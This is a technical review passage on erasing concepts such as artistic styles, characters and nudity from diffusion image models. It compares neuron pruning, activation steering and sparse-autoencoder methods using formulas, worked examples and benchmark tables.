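In *A Single Neuron Works*, He, Weng and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim about locality. Their "neuron" is a feature of a sparse autoencoder trained on the output of the ninth block of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. The autoencoder rewrites each text vector as a combination of 32 of its 3,072 features.

To find the feature for a concept, they used 100 pairs of prompts, such as one about a knife on a wooden desk and one about a tool on the same desk. They kept the features that were active for the concept prompts but never for their counterparts, and ranked them by how often and how strongly they were active. To erase the concept, they subtracted the top feature's contribution from the text vector:

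$$h' = h - \lambda\, a\, d$$

where $a$ is the feature's activation for words that describe the concept, $d$ is the direction that the autoencoder learned for it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength.

For nudity, removing one feature was nearly as effective as removing 20. The experiments compared different numbers of features in detail only for this concept. They also tested removing violence, guns and knives, but no artistic styles.

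A direction $d$ generally has non-zero values in many of the 768 entries of a text vector, so subtracting it can change many of the encoder's own neurons at once. A concept could be spread over all 768 entries and still correspond to a single feature, so the result doesn't show that the original network stores the concept in one place. The training data may also have made single features more likely. The autoencoder was trained on 30,000 prompts chosen mainly for harmful content, including prompts from the benchmark that He and colleagues later used for testing. An autoencoder trained on ordinary captions might not have a single feature for each of these concepts.

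*SAEmnesia* (2025) goes further and trains its autoencoder with supervision so that each concept has exactly one feature. This is useful because changing one number can then erase a concept. But the training forces this arrangement, so it isn't evidence that the network was already organised that way. *SAEmnesia* starts from the observation that an ordinary neuron can encode several unrelated concepts.

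### Comparisons with random neurons

If switching off some neurons removes a church from a picture, switching off the same number of other neurons might also remove it. A comparison with random neurons from the same layers would show how much the effect depends on which neurons are switched off. None of the main experiments above includes this comparison.

| Study | Switched off | Closest comparison |
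|---|---|---|
| Chavhan and colleagues | 1 to 3 percent of one matrix per feed-forward layer | weights that matter more without the concept |
| Basu and colleagues | 30 to 100 of 1,280 key or value entries | a different prompt in the same layers |
| Yang and colleagues | about 0.001 percent of weights | the smallest 10 percent of weights |
| He and colleagues | 1 to 20 of 3,072 autoencoder features | smaller and larger sets of features |

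Chavhan and colleagues come closest to a proper control. In their example pictures, pruning high-scoring weights that mattered more when the prompt left out Van Gogh's name distorted the object but kept his style. Pruning the weights selected for Van Gogh removed his style but kept the object. The choice of weights clearly matters in those examples, but Chavhan and colleagues give no scores for this test and don't compare Van Gogh's weights with Monet's.

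The comparison by Yang and colleagues, however, suggests that some of the benefit of pruning doesn't depend on finding weights for a particular concept. They removed the smallest 10 percent of the model's weights, regardless of concept, either before or after an ESD edit for nudity. Both versions erased nudity more reliably than ESD alone, although their trained mask still worked best and removed far fewer weights.

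Even a random control could be too weak a comparison, because ConceptPrune selects weights with high scores, and removing those should affect a picture more than removing the same number of average ones. A fairer control would be to prune random weights with similar scores from the same layers. Another would be to prune the weights selected for Monet and check whether the model can still imitate Van Gogh. Park and colleagues' study of attention heads included a random order, which shows that this kind of comparison is practical.

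Such controls would also help settle whether concepts share neurons. The lost dog breeds, the missing people and the worse image quality all suggest that they do. But ablating an active channel in each of 22 layers might harm image quality no matter which channels were chosen. Telling sharing apart from general damage would require measuring how much the sets of neurons for different concepts overlap and how ablating each set affects the other concepts.

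### Lessons from memorized images

Memorized images provide a stricter test of whether content can be located in a few neurons. A memorized image is a training picture that the model reproduces almost exactly, typically when given its original caption. Researchers can compare the output directly with the training picture, so they can judge whether removal succeeded with much less doubt than for a painter's style.

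*Finding NeMo* (2024) traces memorized images to individual neurons and reports that pruning these neurons reduces copying without significantly affecting overall performance. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) finds that different groups of memorized prompts lead to very similar sets of neurons in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and that pruning also reduces copying in version 2.0. Both papers conclude that memorization is localized.

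*Finding DoRI* (2025) disputes this. It reports that pruning fails to remove memorized images unless it also harms general image quality, because text embeddings other than the original caption's can still produce the memorized images. These embeddings are spread widely over the embedding space, and two that produce the same image can cause quite different activations. Different pruning methods also select inconsistent sets of weights for the same image. The paper reports more robust results from further training that doesn't assume the image is stored in a particular location.

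The high overlap in the 2024 subspace paper is consistent with this, because it comes from applying one method to different prompts, while *Finding DoRI* compares different methods on one image. Suppose that copying a picture from its caption requires neuron A to activate neuron B. A method based on unusual activity near the prompt might select A every time, while one applied closer to the output might select B every time. Each method would seem reliable, and pruning either neuron would stop the caption from reproducing the picture. But another embedding could still produce it through neurons C and D.

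The overlap may even be evidence that these neurons don't store the memorized pictures. If nearly the same neurons matter for many different pictures, they probably control copying in general, since a small shared set is unlikely to hold the details of each one.

These results apply only partly to concepts. A model that no longer copies one photograph of a church can still draw churches, so the success in *Finding NeMo* is weak evidence that pruning can remove a whole concept. That paper distinguishes neurons that memorize a prompt from neurons that generate a concept. The failures in *Finding DoRI* seem more relevant, because a concept covers many pictures, and there should be at least as many ways to trigger it as there are to trigger a single image. But memorized images are unusual, and a model may handle them differently from things it has learned from many examples. One would have to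 repeat the tests with concepts to be sure.

The experiments on Van Gogh's style already resemble one of those tests. Chavhan and colleagues removed the style from Stable Diffusion 1.5 by pruning only feed-forward weights, while Yang and colleagues removed it from version 1.4, which has the same architecture, by pruning only cross-attention weights. The two sets of weights can't overlap, so at most one could be the only place where the style is stored. More likely, generating an image in his style from his name requires both kinds of layer, and an edit to either is enough to disrupt it.

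## Concepts as directions in activation space, and steering away from them

The single "neuron" that He and colleagues removed from text vectors was a direction, a fixed pattern across all 768 entries of the vector. Other researchers have looked for such directions inside the denoising network. If adding a pattern to a layer's activations makes any picture look more like a Van Gogh, subtracting it should weaken the style, without anyone having to identify the neurons that produce it. This method, called steering, changes the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged.

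### A projection and its side effects

The simplest way to find a direction is to run the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and "a cat". The experimenter averages a layer's activations over each group, subtracts one average from the other, and scales the result to length 1:

$$v = \frac{\bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}}{\|\bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}\|}$$

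The dot product $h\cdot v$ then measures how far an activation $h$ extends along the concept's direction, and steering subtracts a multiple of that amount:

$$h' = h - b\,(h\cdot v)\,v$$

Suppose activations have only two numbers, $v$ is (1, 0), and the activation for a Van Gogh cat is (3, 2). Its dot product with $v$ is 3. With $b$ = 1, the activation becomes (0, 2), which has no component along $v$. With $b$ = 2, it becomes (−3, 2), which is as long as the original but points away from the concept. The second number, which might represent the cat, stays the same in both cases.

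Steering away from one concept also weakens others whose directions overlap with it. Suppose Monet's style has a direction $u$ of about (0.5, 0.87), at 60 degrees to the Van Gogh direction $v$. A Monet picture with strength 4 has the activation (2, 3.46), and its dot product with $v$ is 2, although the prompt never mentioned Van Gogh. Steering with $b$ = 1 changes the activation to (0, 3.46) and reduces its component along $u$ from 4 to 3, so Monet's style loses a quarter of its strength. With $b$ = 2 it loses half. In general, a concept at angle $\theta$ to $v$ retains the fraction $1 - b\cos^2\theta$ of its strength, so only concepts at right angles to $v$ are unaffected.

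### Directions in the U-Net's bottleneck

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, looked for directions in the activations of the U-Net's bottleneck, its deepest layer, where the grid of activations is smallest. They call the space of these activations h-space. Their models took no text prompts, and each generated one kind of image, such as faces, dogs or churches.

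The direction for smiling came from a small network trained to produce a shift $\Delta h_t$ for each timestep while the diffusion model stayed frozen. The training loss used CLIP to push the edited picture to differ from the original in the same way that the text "smiling face" differs from "face", and a second term penalised other changes. Training used 1,000 pictures and took about 20 minutes.

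Kwon and colleagues also changed the sampler. Each sampling step combines an estimate of the finished picture with a term that points back towards the current noisy one. Shifting the noise prediction alters both, and the two changes nearly cancel out, so the modified sampler applies the shift only to the estimate.

The resulting directions behaved much like those in the two-number example. A shift optimised on one face also made other faces smile, whereas the same procedure applied directly to the predicted noise distorted them. Larger multiples of the shift broadened the smile and negative multiples reduced it, although training had never used such multiples. Adding the shifts for "young" and "sad" produced faces with both attributes. Using one average shift for all the edited timesteps gave almost the same pictures as using a separate shift for each, at least for attributes common in the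 training data.

Kwon and colleagues also tried a shift in a random direction, as large as the one for smiling. It changed the pictures only slightly and left them realistic, so the effect depends on the direction of the shift and not just its size. The main experiments on switching off neurons lacked this kind of control.

Most of this evidence is example pictures, and the edits seldom changed a picture's overall style or background objects, both of which matter for erasure. The model trained on churches could also be steered to draw factories and department stores, which were not in its training data, so a direction that produces a concept is weak evidence that the model had learned the concept as such.

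*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that the bottleneck's activations, called h-space, determine most of a picture's high-level content but don't fully specify the picture. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that in a latent diffusion model, different artists' pictures form separate clusters in h-space at each of four noise levels. Style can therefore be identified from h-space, but the clustering doesn't show that subtracting a direction would remove it.

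### Learning a vector for Stable Diffusion

Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, brought the idea to Stable Diffusion 1.4. To learn a vector for "female", they generated 1,000 pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a woman". They then looked for the vector $c$ that best helped the frozen model denoise those pictures when the prompt said only "a photo of a person":

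$$c^* = \arg\min_c\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, y^-, c)\big\|^2$$

Here $y^-$ is the prompt without the concept. It doesn't mention gender, so the vector has to supply that information. The sampler then adds the same vector to the bottleneck at every step, without Kwon and colleagues' separate treatment of the two terms.

The vectors transferred well to new prompts. Li and colleagues added either the male or the female vector at random to pictures of 36 professions. On a scale where 0 means an equal split and 1 means everyone has the same gender, the average imbalance fell from 0.68 to 0.17. In example pictures, a running vector learned from pictures of dogs also made cats and people run.

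Li and colleagues found that learning an opposite vector removes a concept more effectively than learning the concept's own vector and subtracting it. To get the opposite vector, they generated pictures while using guidance to push away from a word such as "sexual", then learned the vector that reproduced those pictures without the guidance. If the concept lay exactly along one line, the two approaches should work equally well. Either the linear description is only approximate here, or the concept's learned vector captured only part of it.

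On the I2P benchmark of inappropriate content, adding two vectors, one pointing away from sexual content and one away from violence, lowered the share of inappropriate pictures from 41 to 27 percent. Adding them to a model already edited with ESD lowered its share from 32 to 27 percent. On ordinary COCO captions, the CLIP score fell only from 31.33 to 31.03, while FID rose from 14.09 to 15.98. The method therefore did little damage to ordinary pictures but left most of the inappropriate content in place. The sampler adds the same amount of the vectors to every picture, however much of the concept is present.

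### Steering the output of cross-attention

*CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the amount of steering at each position in the image. It uses the difference of averages described above, computed from the output of every cross-attention layer at every denoising step, with 50 pairs of prompts for characters such as Snoopy and 210 for more abstract concepts. During generation, it applies the projection formula at each position with $b$ = 2. In most tests, it does this only where the dot product is positive.

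The dot products show how readily a concept can be read from the activations. In one layer of SDXL at the first step, they were high where Snoopy would later appear, and low everywhere in pictures of Pikachu or a dog. Vectors also transferred between related models. Gaintseva and colleagues computed them from a single step of SDXL-Turbo, a version of SDXL trained to generate images in very few steps, and used them at every step of SDXL.

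In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, GPT-4o judged which artist's style each picture imitated. It named Van Gogh for 95 percent of the original model's pictures and 25 percent after steering. For Kelly McKernan, a contemporary artist, the figure fell from 80 to 5 percent. Van Gogh's style was again the harder one to remove, and removing it did more damage to other styles. Accuracy for the other artists fell from 95 to 86 percent, compared with a fall from 83 to 81 percent when McKernan's style was removed. On I2P, the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected fell from 646 to 7.

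Steering also worked in an example where the prompt didn't name the concept. After Gaintseva and colleagues erased Mickey, the prompt "a mouse from Disneyland" no longer produced him, though it still did with SPM and DoCo, two earlier methods that rely on training. This makes sense because the projection acts on the output of cross-attention, whichever words led to it.

*SHIFT* (2026) applies similar contrastive prompt pairs to diffusion transformers such as Flux. It steers the text tokens as they leave a block.

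### Protecting the concepts that overlap

Steering only where the dot product is positive doesn't solve the overlap problem, because Monet's dot product in the example was positive too. In *RASteer*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in Stable Diffusion. CASteer's rule wrongly steered 65 percent of activations from concepts that should have been kept, and it missed 21 percent of those from the target. When they used the rule to erase Sonic, Snoopy turned into an ordinary dog.

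Their method, RASteer, also computes directions for the concepts to keep. It finds a set of perpendicular unit vectors $u_i$ that span those directions and removes part of the overlap from $v$ before steering:

$$d \;\propto\; v - \lambda \sum_i (u_i\cdot v)\,u_i, \qquad \lambda = 1 - o, \qquad o = \sum_i (u_i\cdot v)^2$$

The vector $d$, scaled to length 1, replaces $v$. The overlap $o$ is 0 when the target is perpendicular to all the kept directions and 1 when it lies entirely in their span. RASteer measures $o$ separately at each layer and step.

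In the Monet example, $o$ is $\cos^2 60° = 0.25$, so $\lambda$ is 0.75. With $b$ = 2, the three possible choices give these results:

| Direction used for steering | Monet's strength afterwards (%) | Van Gogh's component afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ itself | 50 | −100 |
| $v$ with all the overlap removed ($\lambda$ = 1) | 100 | −50 |
| RASteer ($\lambda$ = 0.75) | 96 | −72 |

Removing all the overlap protects Monet perfectly but weakens the push away from Van Gogh. Wu and colleagues saw the same problem in practice when Snoopy remained recognisable after they removed all the overlap from his direction. Their compromise accepts slightly less protection in exchange for a stronger push.

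They compared RASteer with earlier methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using CLIP as a classifier. The next table shows how often CLIP recognised the erased concept, and its average recognition rate for the three kept concepts. FID here measures how much the pictures of kept concepts differ from the original model's.

| Method | Snoopy (%) | Other characters (%) | Their FID | Van Gogh (%) | Other painters (%) | Their FID |
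|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.3 | 99.6 | 0 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 0 |
| ESD-x | 67.5 | 87.4 | 147 | 37.1 | 89.9 | 142 |
| UCE | 82.9 | 99.0 | 79 | 73.3 | 98.2 | 78 |
| RECE | 46.2 | 96.3 | 88 | 47.1 | 98.2 | 67 |
| CASteer | 35.0 | 95.7 | 127 | 33.3 | 95.9 | 155 |
| RASteer | 10.8 | 99.5 | 71 | 32.9 | 98.8 | 86 |

RASteer erases Snoopy better than CASteer does and also better preserves other concepts. When the target is Van Gogh's style, RASteer improves only preservation. The classifier results for the style are almost the same with both methods, and its CLIP score is slightly higher with RASteer (23.4 compared with 20.4), which suggests weaker erasure.

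The preservation figures favor RASteer because they were measured on characters and painters whose directions it had protected. Ordinary COCO captions are a fairer test. After nudity was removed, RASteer changed the images generated from those captions by 0.304 on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance, compared with 0.351 for CASteer. RASteer still does better, but by a much smaller margin than on the protected characters and painters.

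Steering just one of three groups of cross-attention layers made Snoopy as hard to recognise as steering all three, but steering either of the other groups alone left recognition above 96 percent. This agrees with LocoGen's finding that a few cross-attention layers can control a concept.

Upman et al. apply a similar correction to the value vectors in cross-attention, giving less weight to directions in which a small set of kept concepts varies. When they erased Bruce Lee with the protection set too high, the CLIP score for his name stayed at about 30, close to the original model's, compared with about 17 at a suitable setting. Their results also show that preservation is hard to measure, because FID and CLIP score can rank two methods differently. When they erased Snoopy, the FID for SpongeBob was 7.4, slightly better than with AdaVD, an earlier method that doesn't protect kept concepts.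 But SpongeBob's CLIP score fell from 27.3 to 22.7, while AdaVD left it unchanged.

Results from different papers are even less comparable. SAeUron, which steers with a sparse autoencoder, left 18 detected body parts on I2P in Gaintseva and colleagues' table but 372 in Wu and colleagues' rerun. CASteer left 7 in Gaintseva's table and 24 in Wu's rerun. Differences this large probably come from how the tests were set up.

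### Why steering is suppression

These experiments show that a concept can be read from activations along a direction, and that moving activations along that direction controls whether the model draws it. They can't show that the model has lost anything, because steering leaves the weights unchanged. Steering depends on a hook, a piece of code that alters a layer's output as the model runs. Without the hook, the same prompt and starting noise produce the same Snoopy as before. Wu and colleagues present this as an advantage, since a provider can switch edits on and off or combine them. *SAEmnesia* points out that detaching a sparse autoencoder likewise restores the original model exactly. Steering therefore suppresses a concept by design, even if no test prompt gets past it.

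The residual and self-attention layers work as before, even while the hook is active. CASteer and RASteer take their directions from cross-attention, so a direction may represent something closer to a request for Snoopy at that location than to visual details such as his ears.

### Folding the projection into the weights

Gaintseva and colleagues describe a way to do without the hook in SDXL and in SANA. A cross-attention layer in these models ends by multiplying its result by a matrix $W$, so the projection can become part of that matrix:

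$$W' = (I - b\,vv^T)\,W = W - b\,v\,(v^T W)$$

Building the steering into the model's weights requires a single direction per layer for all timesteps, which the vectors from SDXL-Turbo provide. It also means steering at every position, because multiplying by a fixed matrix can't limit the steering to positions where the dot product is positive. The edited model runs as fast as the original, and any copy of it includes the edit.

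The edit destroys information when $b$ = 1 but not when $b$ = 2, even though $b$ = 2 pushes harder against the concept. With $b$ = 1, the value that Gaintseva and colleagues use in their folding formula, the outputs (3, 2) and (5, 2) both become (0, 2), so nobody can recover the first number from the edited weights alone. With $b$ = 2, the value in their main experiments, the outputs become (−3, 2) and (−5, 2). Applying the same reflection again restores the original matrix exactly, so someone who knew $v$ could undo the edit without a copy of the original model.

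The change to $W$ is also low-rank, since it is the product of a column $v$ and a row $v^T W$. In this respect it resembles Concept Sliders, which Gandikota and other researchers introduced in 2023. A slider is a direction in the space of weights. Its training resembles ESD's but uses a pair of opposite descriptions, such as an old and a young person, to learn two thin matrices $B$ and $A$. The model then runs with $W + a\,BA$, where a user can raise $a$ to strengthen the attribute or make it negative to weaken it. Setting $a$ to zero restores the original model. Even after a slider is saved into the weights, anyone who has $B$, $A$ and $a$ can reverse it by subtracting $a\,BA$.

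So only folding with $b$ = 1 removes anything that can't be recovered from the edited weights, and in a layer with 1,280 outputs it removes just one dimension. That layer can no longer output anything along $v$, whatever the prompt says, which is a broader block than UCE's change to how particular words act. But the layer adds its output to activations from earlier layers, which may have their own component along $v$, and later layers can still respond to that component. If $v$ carried only the request for Snoopy, the edited model has lost one way of receiving the request but may still be able to draw him. One could test this by giving the folded model a noisy latent in which Snoopy is faintly visible and checking whether it completes him.

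## Sparse autoencoder features as handles for removing concepts

In the two-number example, steering away from Van Gogh also weakened Monet's style, because the two painters' directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may avoid this, because it has many features but rewrites each activation as a sum of only a few of them. If Van Gogh's feature isn't part of the sum for a Monet picture, removing that feature doesn't change the picture.

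### How a Top-K sparse autoencoder works

The encoder computes one score per feature and keeps only the $k$ largest. The decoder then adds up the directions of the features that remain:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $z$ is the list of scores after TopK has set all but the $k$ largest to zero, and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, usually with a small extra term to revive features that have stopped activating. Training needs no labels, so researchers must work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

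Suppose an SAE has three features for activations of two numbers, with $k$ = 1 and no offset, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. The Monet picture from the earlier example has the activation (2, 3.46):

| Feature | Direction | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Monet | (0.5, 0.87) | 4 | 4 |
| Hokusai | (−0.5, 0.87) | 2 | 0 |

The decoder returns 4 × (0.5, 0.87), which is the original activation apart from rounding. The SAE sets the score for Van Gogh's feature to zero, so suppressing that feature doesn't change the Monet picture. A projection would have subtracted the activation's overlap of 2 with Van Gogh's direction.

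The first number in the activation changes for all three painters, so switching off that neuron would affect all of them. Sharing neurons lets a network represent more concepts than it has neurons, as long as few of the concepts occur together. An SAE is meant to separate the concepts by having many more features than the activation has numbers. It may fail, because training only rewards accurate reconstruction from a few features. Two concepts that often appear together can share a feature, and one concept can be split among several.

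### What the features do in SDXL Turbo

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on activations from SDXL Turbo as it generated pictures in a single step. They chose the four of the U-Net's eleven cross-attention blocks that had the greatest effect on the picture. They recorded how each block changed the activations at 16 by 16 positions for 1.5 million prompts, which gave 384 million vectors per block. Their best SAEs have 5,120 features, of which 160 are active at a time.

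They then added or subtracted single features in chosen regions while the model generated a picture. From the results, they suggest a role for each block:

| Block | Part of the U-Net | Suggested role |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | downward | overall composition |
| mid.0 | middle | abstract content; changing it has little effect |
| up.0.0 | upward | details of objects |
| up.0.1 | upward | colour, texture and style |

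To measure these effects, they ran pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as a pig instead of a bunny, from the same starting noise. In the bunny's region of the picture, they subtracted some of the bunny's features and added the pig's. Most of the selected features came from up.0.1 when an edit changed colour, material, background or style, and from up.0.0 for other edits. Few came from down.2.1, perhaps because two pictures with the same noise and similar prompts already share a composition.

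In eight of nine kinds of edit, SAE features brought the picture closer to the new prompt than single neurons or direct activation steering did for the same amount of change. The exception was deleting an object, the edit most like erasure. The object sometimes moved to another part of the picture, since subtracting features in one region doesn't remove the object from the prompt.

Without further training, the features also worked when SDXL Turbo ran for four steps and in the original SDXL. But Surkov and colleagues found that direct steering was also highly effective, so the features' advantage was precision.

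### SAeUron, step by step

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, turned SAE features into an erasure method. They tested it on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object and 50 styles that comes with its own version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned to draw them. The method has six steps:

1. Find the blocks to work on. Cywiński and Deja bypassed one cross-attention block at a time. Bypassing up.1.2 removed almost all of the style. Bypassing up.1.1 damaged objects most, although they remained visible.
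2. Train one SAE on the output of each of these two blocks, using all 50 denoising steps of pictures from 81,600 prompts. Each SAE has 20,480 features for activations of 1,280 numbers, and about 32 features are active at each position.
3. Score every feature for the target concept at every timestep.
4. Select the features with the highest scores. This gave one feature per timestep for a style and an average of 1.9 for an object.
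5. During sampling, multiply a selected feature by a negative number wherever it is more active than its average.
6. Decode the result, add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and pass it to the next block.

The score in the third step compares a feature's share of all feature activity in pictures with the concept $c$ and in pictures without it:

$$\text{score}(i,t,c) = \frac{\mu_i(t,c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(t,c)} - \frac{\mu_i(t,\neg c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(t,\neg c)}$$

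Here $\mu_i(t,c)$ is the average activation of feature $i$ at timestep $t$. If a feature accounts for 2 percent of the activity in pictures of cats and 0.5 percent in other pictures, its score is 0.015. In the fifth step, the new activation is

$$z_i' = \gamma_c\,\mu_i(t,c)\,z_i$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the negative multiplier. A value of −1 was enough for every style, but for objects the best value ranged from −1 for jellyfish to −30 for cats.

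UnlearnCanvas uses classifiers to calculate three percentages: how often they no longer recognise the target in the pictures, how often they still recognise other concepts of the same kind, and how often they still recognise concepts of the other kind (styles, if the target is an object). The comparison includes SalUn, which trains only the weights that matter most for the target according to their gradients.

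| Target | Method | Erased (%) | Same kind kept (%) | Other kind kept (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | SAeUron | 96.76 | 98.70 | 98.10 | 97.85 |
| Style | ESD | 98.58 | 80.97 | 93.96 | 91.17 |
| Style | UCE | 98.40 | 60.22 | 47.71 | 68.78 |
| Object | SAeUron | 84.23 | 90.05 | 76.78 | 83.69 |
| Object | SalUn | 86.91 | 96.35 | 99.59 | 94.28 |
| Object | ESD | 92.15 | 55.78 | 44.23 | 64.05 |
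| Object | UCE | 94.31 | 39.35 | 34.67 | 56.11 |

Of the ten methods tested, SAeUron had the best average for styles and the second best for objects, after SalUn. ESD and UCE erased styles and objects slightly more often than SAeUron but did much more damage to everything else. The gap between styles and objects fits the bypass test, in which a single block controlled style much more completely than it controlled objects.

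The selected features clearly influence the picture. When Cywiński and Deja added a style's feature while the model ran with an empty prompt, the pictures took on that style. But these features may not contain most of what the model represents about a concept. A simple classifier could identify objects accurately from the selected features alone at most timesteps, but it also did much better than chance with the same number of randomly chosen features, so information about an object must be spread over many features.

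The features also depend on the SAE's training images. When the SAE was trained on only 25 of the 50 styles, the method erased those styles in 99.76 percent of cases but the other 25 in only 51 percent. Users would want to erase concepts that nobody anticipated when training the SAE, so the main results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice.

Classifier scores can both understate and overstate erasure. *SAEmnesia* reports that an automated search for prompts that restore erased objects cut the share of pictures counted as erased from 83.70 to 34.20 percent. Cywiński and Deja argue that most of these apparent recoveries are false. SAeUron often removes an object without replacing it, so the classifier's label is a guess. If the label were random among 20 objects on each of 40 attempts, the erased object would come up at least once in 87 percent of cases. The CLIP score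 for the erased object barely rose after the search, from 0.2329 to 0.2403, which supports their explanation. But random labels would also raise the original erasure score, since even a grey smudge would count as erased 95 percent of the time.

### Features in the text encoder

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, trained their SAE on the output of the tenth of the 12 layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. To steer, they pass a phrase for the concept through the SAE and add the result to the prompt's vectors $x$:

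$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}\big(\lambda\, z(x_C)\big)$$

Here $x_C$ holds the text encoder's vectors for the phrase, $z(x_C)$ their feature scores, and $\lambda$ the strength, which is negative for removal. The method uses all features active for the phrase, whereas He and colleagues picked the best one.

This equation is close to ordinary steering. The decoder's output for the phrase approximates $x_C - b_{\text{pre}}$, so with $\lambda$ = −0.3 the method subtracts roughly 30 percent of the phrase's own text vector, measured from the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$. Subtracting that vector directly would be a useful comparison, because any difference in results would show what the SAE contributes. The method also makes the same subtraction for every prompt, whether or not the prompt contains the concept, while SAeUron acts only at positions where a selected feature is active.

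Working on text has practical advantages. Many image models share a few text encoders, so they can share an SAE, and users can name a new concept without training anything. Kim and Ghadiyaram's main tests, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, concern nudity and violence, but they also applied the method to SDXL Turbo and Flux. On ordinary COCO captions, the CLIP score fell only from 31.3 to 30.8, and FID rose from 16.71 to 18.67. But the method edits the prompt's vectors, so it can't detect a cat that has already begun to form in the latent. SAeUron can in principle detect one because its SAE runs on the denoising network's activations.

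### Tying each concept to one feature

*SAEmnesia* addresses the problem of concepts that are split among several features. It starts from an SAE trained without labels and assigns each of the 20 objects and 50 styles to the feature with the highest score for it. Further training then adds a loss for each concept in a picture:

$$L_{\text{assign}} = -\log \sigma(v)$$

where $v$ is the assigned feature's score before TopK and $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. If $v$ is 0, the loss is 0.69, and if $v$ is 3, it is only 0.05, so training pushes the feature to respond strongly. Another term penalises correlations between object features and style features. After training, the score of the main feature for flowers rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404.

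The assignment loss doesn't stop a second feature from also responding to flowers. A general penalty on activity discourages this only indirectly, so even a strong main feature may not contain everything about the concept.

For objects, *SAEmnesia* reports an average of 91.51 percent across the three UnlearnCanvas measures, compared with 82.29 percent in its rerun of SAeUron. Erasure rose from 87.16 to 94.65 percent and style recognition from 74.14 to 88.48 percent. Tuning also takes fewer trials, because having one feature per concept leaves only seven multipliers to try. Unlabelled features may require trying each multiplier with 30 different numbers of features, or 210 combinations.

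The method still outperforms SAeUron when it erases nine objects at once, but it also still damages many of the concepts it should preserve. The erased objects were missing from 92.4 percent of pictures, compared with 64 percent for SAeUron. Classifiers recognised the remaining concepts only 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 48.4 percent for SAeUron. The concepts of cat and dog can still interfere with each other, because the correlation penalty compares objects only with styles, not with other objects.

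### Separating similar concepts

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, take a different approach to such interference. Their method, SAEParate, lets a concept use several features but trains the SAE to give different concepts different patterns of activity. For each picture, it averages the feature scores over all positions, giving more weight to positions where cross-attention focuses on the concept's name. It then scales the result to length 1, which gives a vector $u_i$. For two pictures $i$ and $j$ of the same concept, the contrastive loss is

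$$-\log \frac{\exp(u_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}{\sum_{m\neq i}\exp(u_i\cdot u_m/\tau)}$$

The sum covers all the other pictures in the batch, and $\tau$ sets how strongly similarity counts. For example, suppose a batch has two pictures of dogs with a similarity of 0.9 and one picture of a cat, and $\tau$ = 0.1. The loss is 0.31 if the cat's similarity to the first dog is 0.8, but below 0.001 if it is 0.2. Training therefore moves cats and dogs apart. SAEParate also gives the encoder a second layer so that it can learn more complicated distinctions.

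When erasing objects, SAEParate scored 95.20 percent for erasure, 95.91 percent for keeping other objects and 94.26 percent for keeping styles. The features it selected for different objects no longer overlapped. In a smaller test of object erasure, the contrastive loss alone raised the average from 84.11 to 90.20 percent, and adding the second encoder layer raised it to 95.18 percent. The second layer without the contrastive loss lowered the average to 80.59 percent, so the larger encoder alone doesn't explain the improvement.

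SAEParate's biggest gain was in removing a combination, such as dogs in a cartoon style, while keeping cartoon flowers and dogs in other styles. It averaged 94.52 percent over four measures, compared with 56.93 percent for SAeUron. But the comparison favours SAEParate, because its training used labels for these exact combinations, while SAeUron's SAE was trained without labels.

How much the repairs improve on SAeUron depends on which reported SAeUron score one uses. SAeUron's average for objects is 83.69 percent in the original paper, 82.29 percent in *SAEmnesia* and about 90 percent in Kim and colleagues' table. SAEParate's average of 95.12 percent is therefore 5 to 13 points higher. SAEmnesia's advantage of 9 points falls to less than 2 against the highest SAeUron figure.

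### Good detectors, poor controls

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) raise a more fundamental objection in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*. They agree that the features reliably detect and locate concepts, but find that steering with them pushes activations far outside the range the denoising network normally produces. Their criticism also applies to SAEmnesia, an earlier method that three of them worked on.

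For example, suppose a cat feature has an average activation of 2 in pictures of cats and an activation of 3 at one position. With a multiplier of −5, SAeUron's formula changes the 3 to −5 × 2 × 3 = −30. The decoder then subtracts ten times as much of the cat direction as was originally there. Multiplying by zero would avoid this, but it would leave any information about cats in other features, as well as the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which is 18 to 20 percent of the variance in SAeUron. This may be why erasing objects takes such large multipliers.

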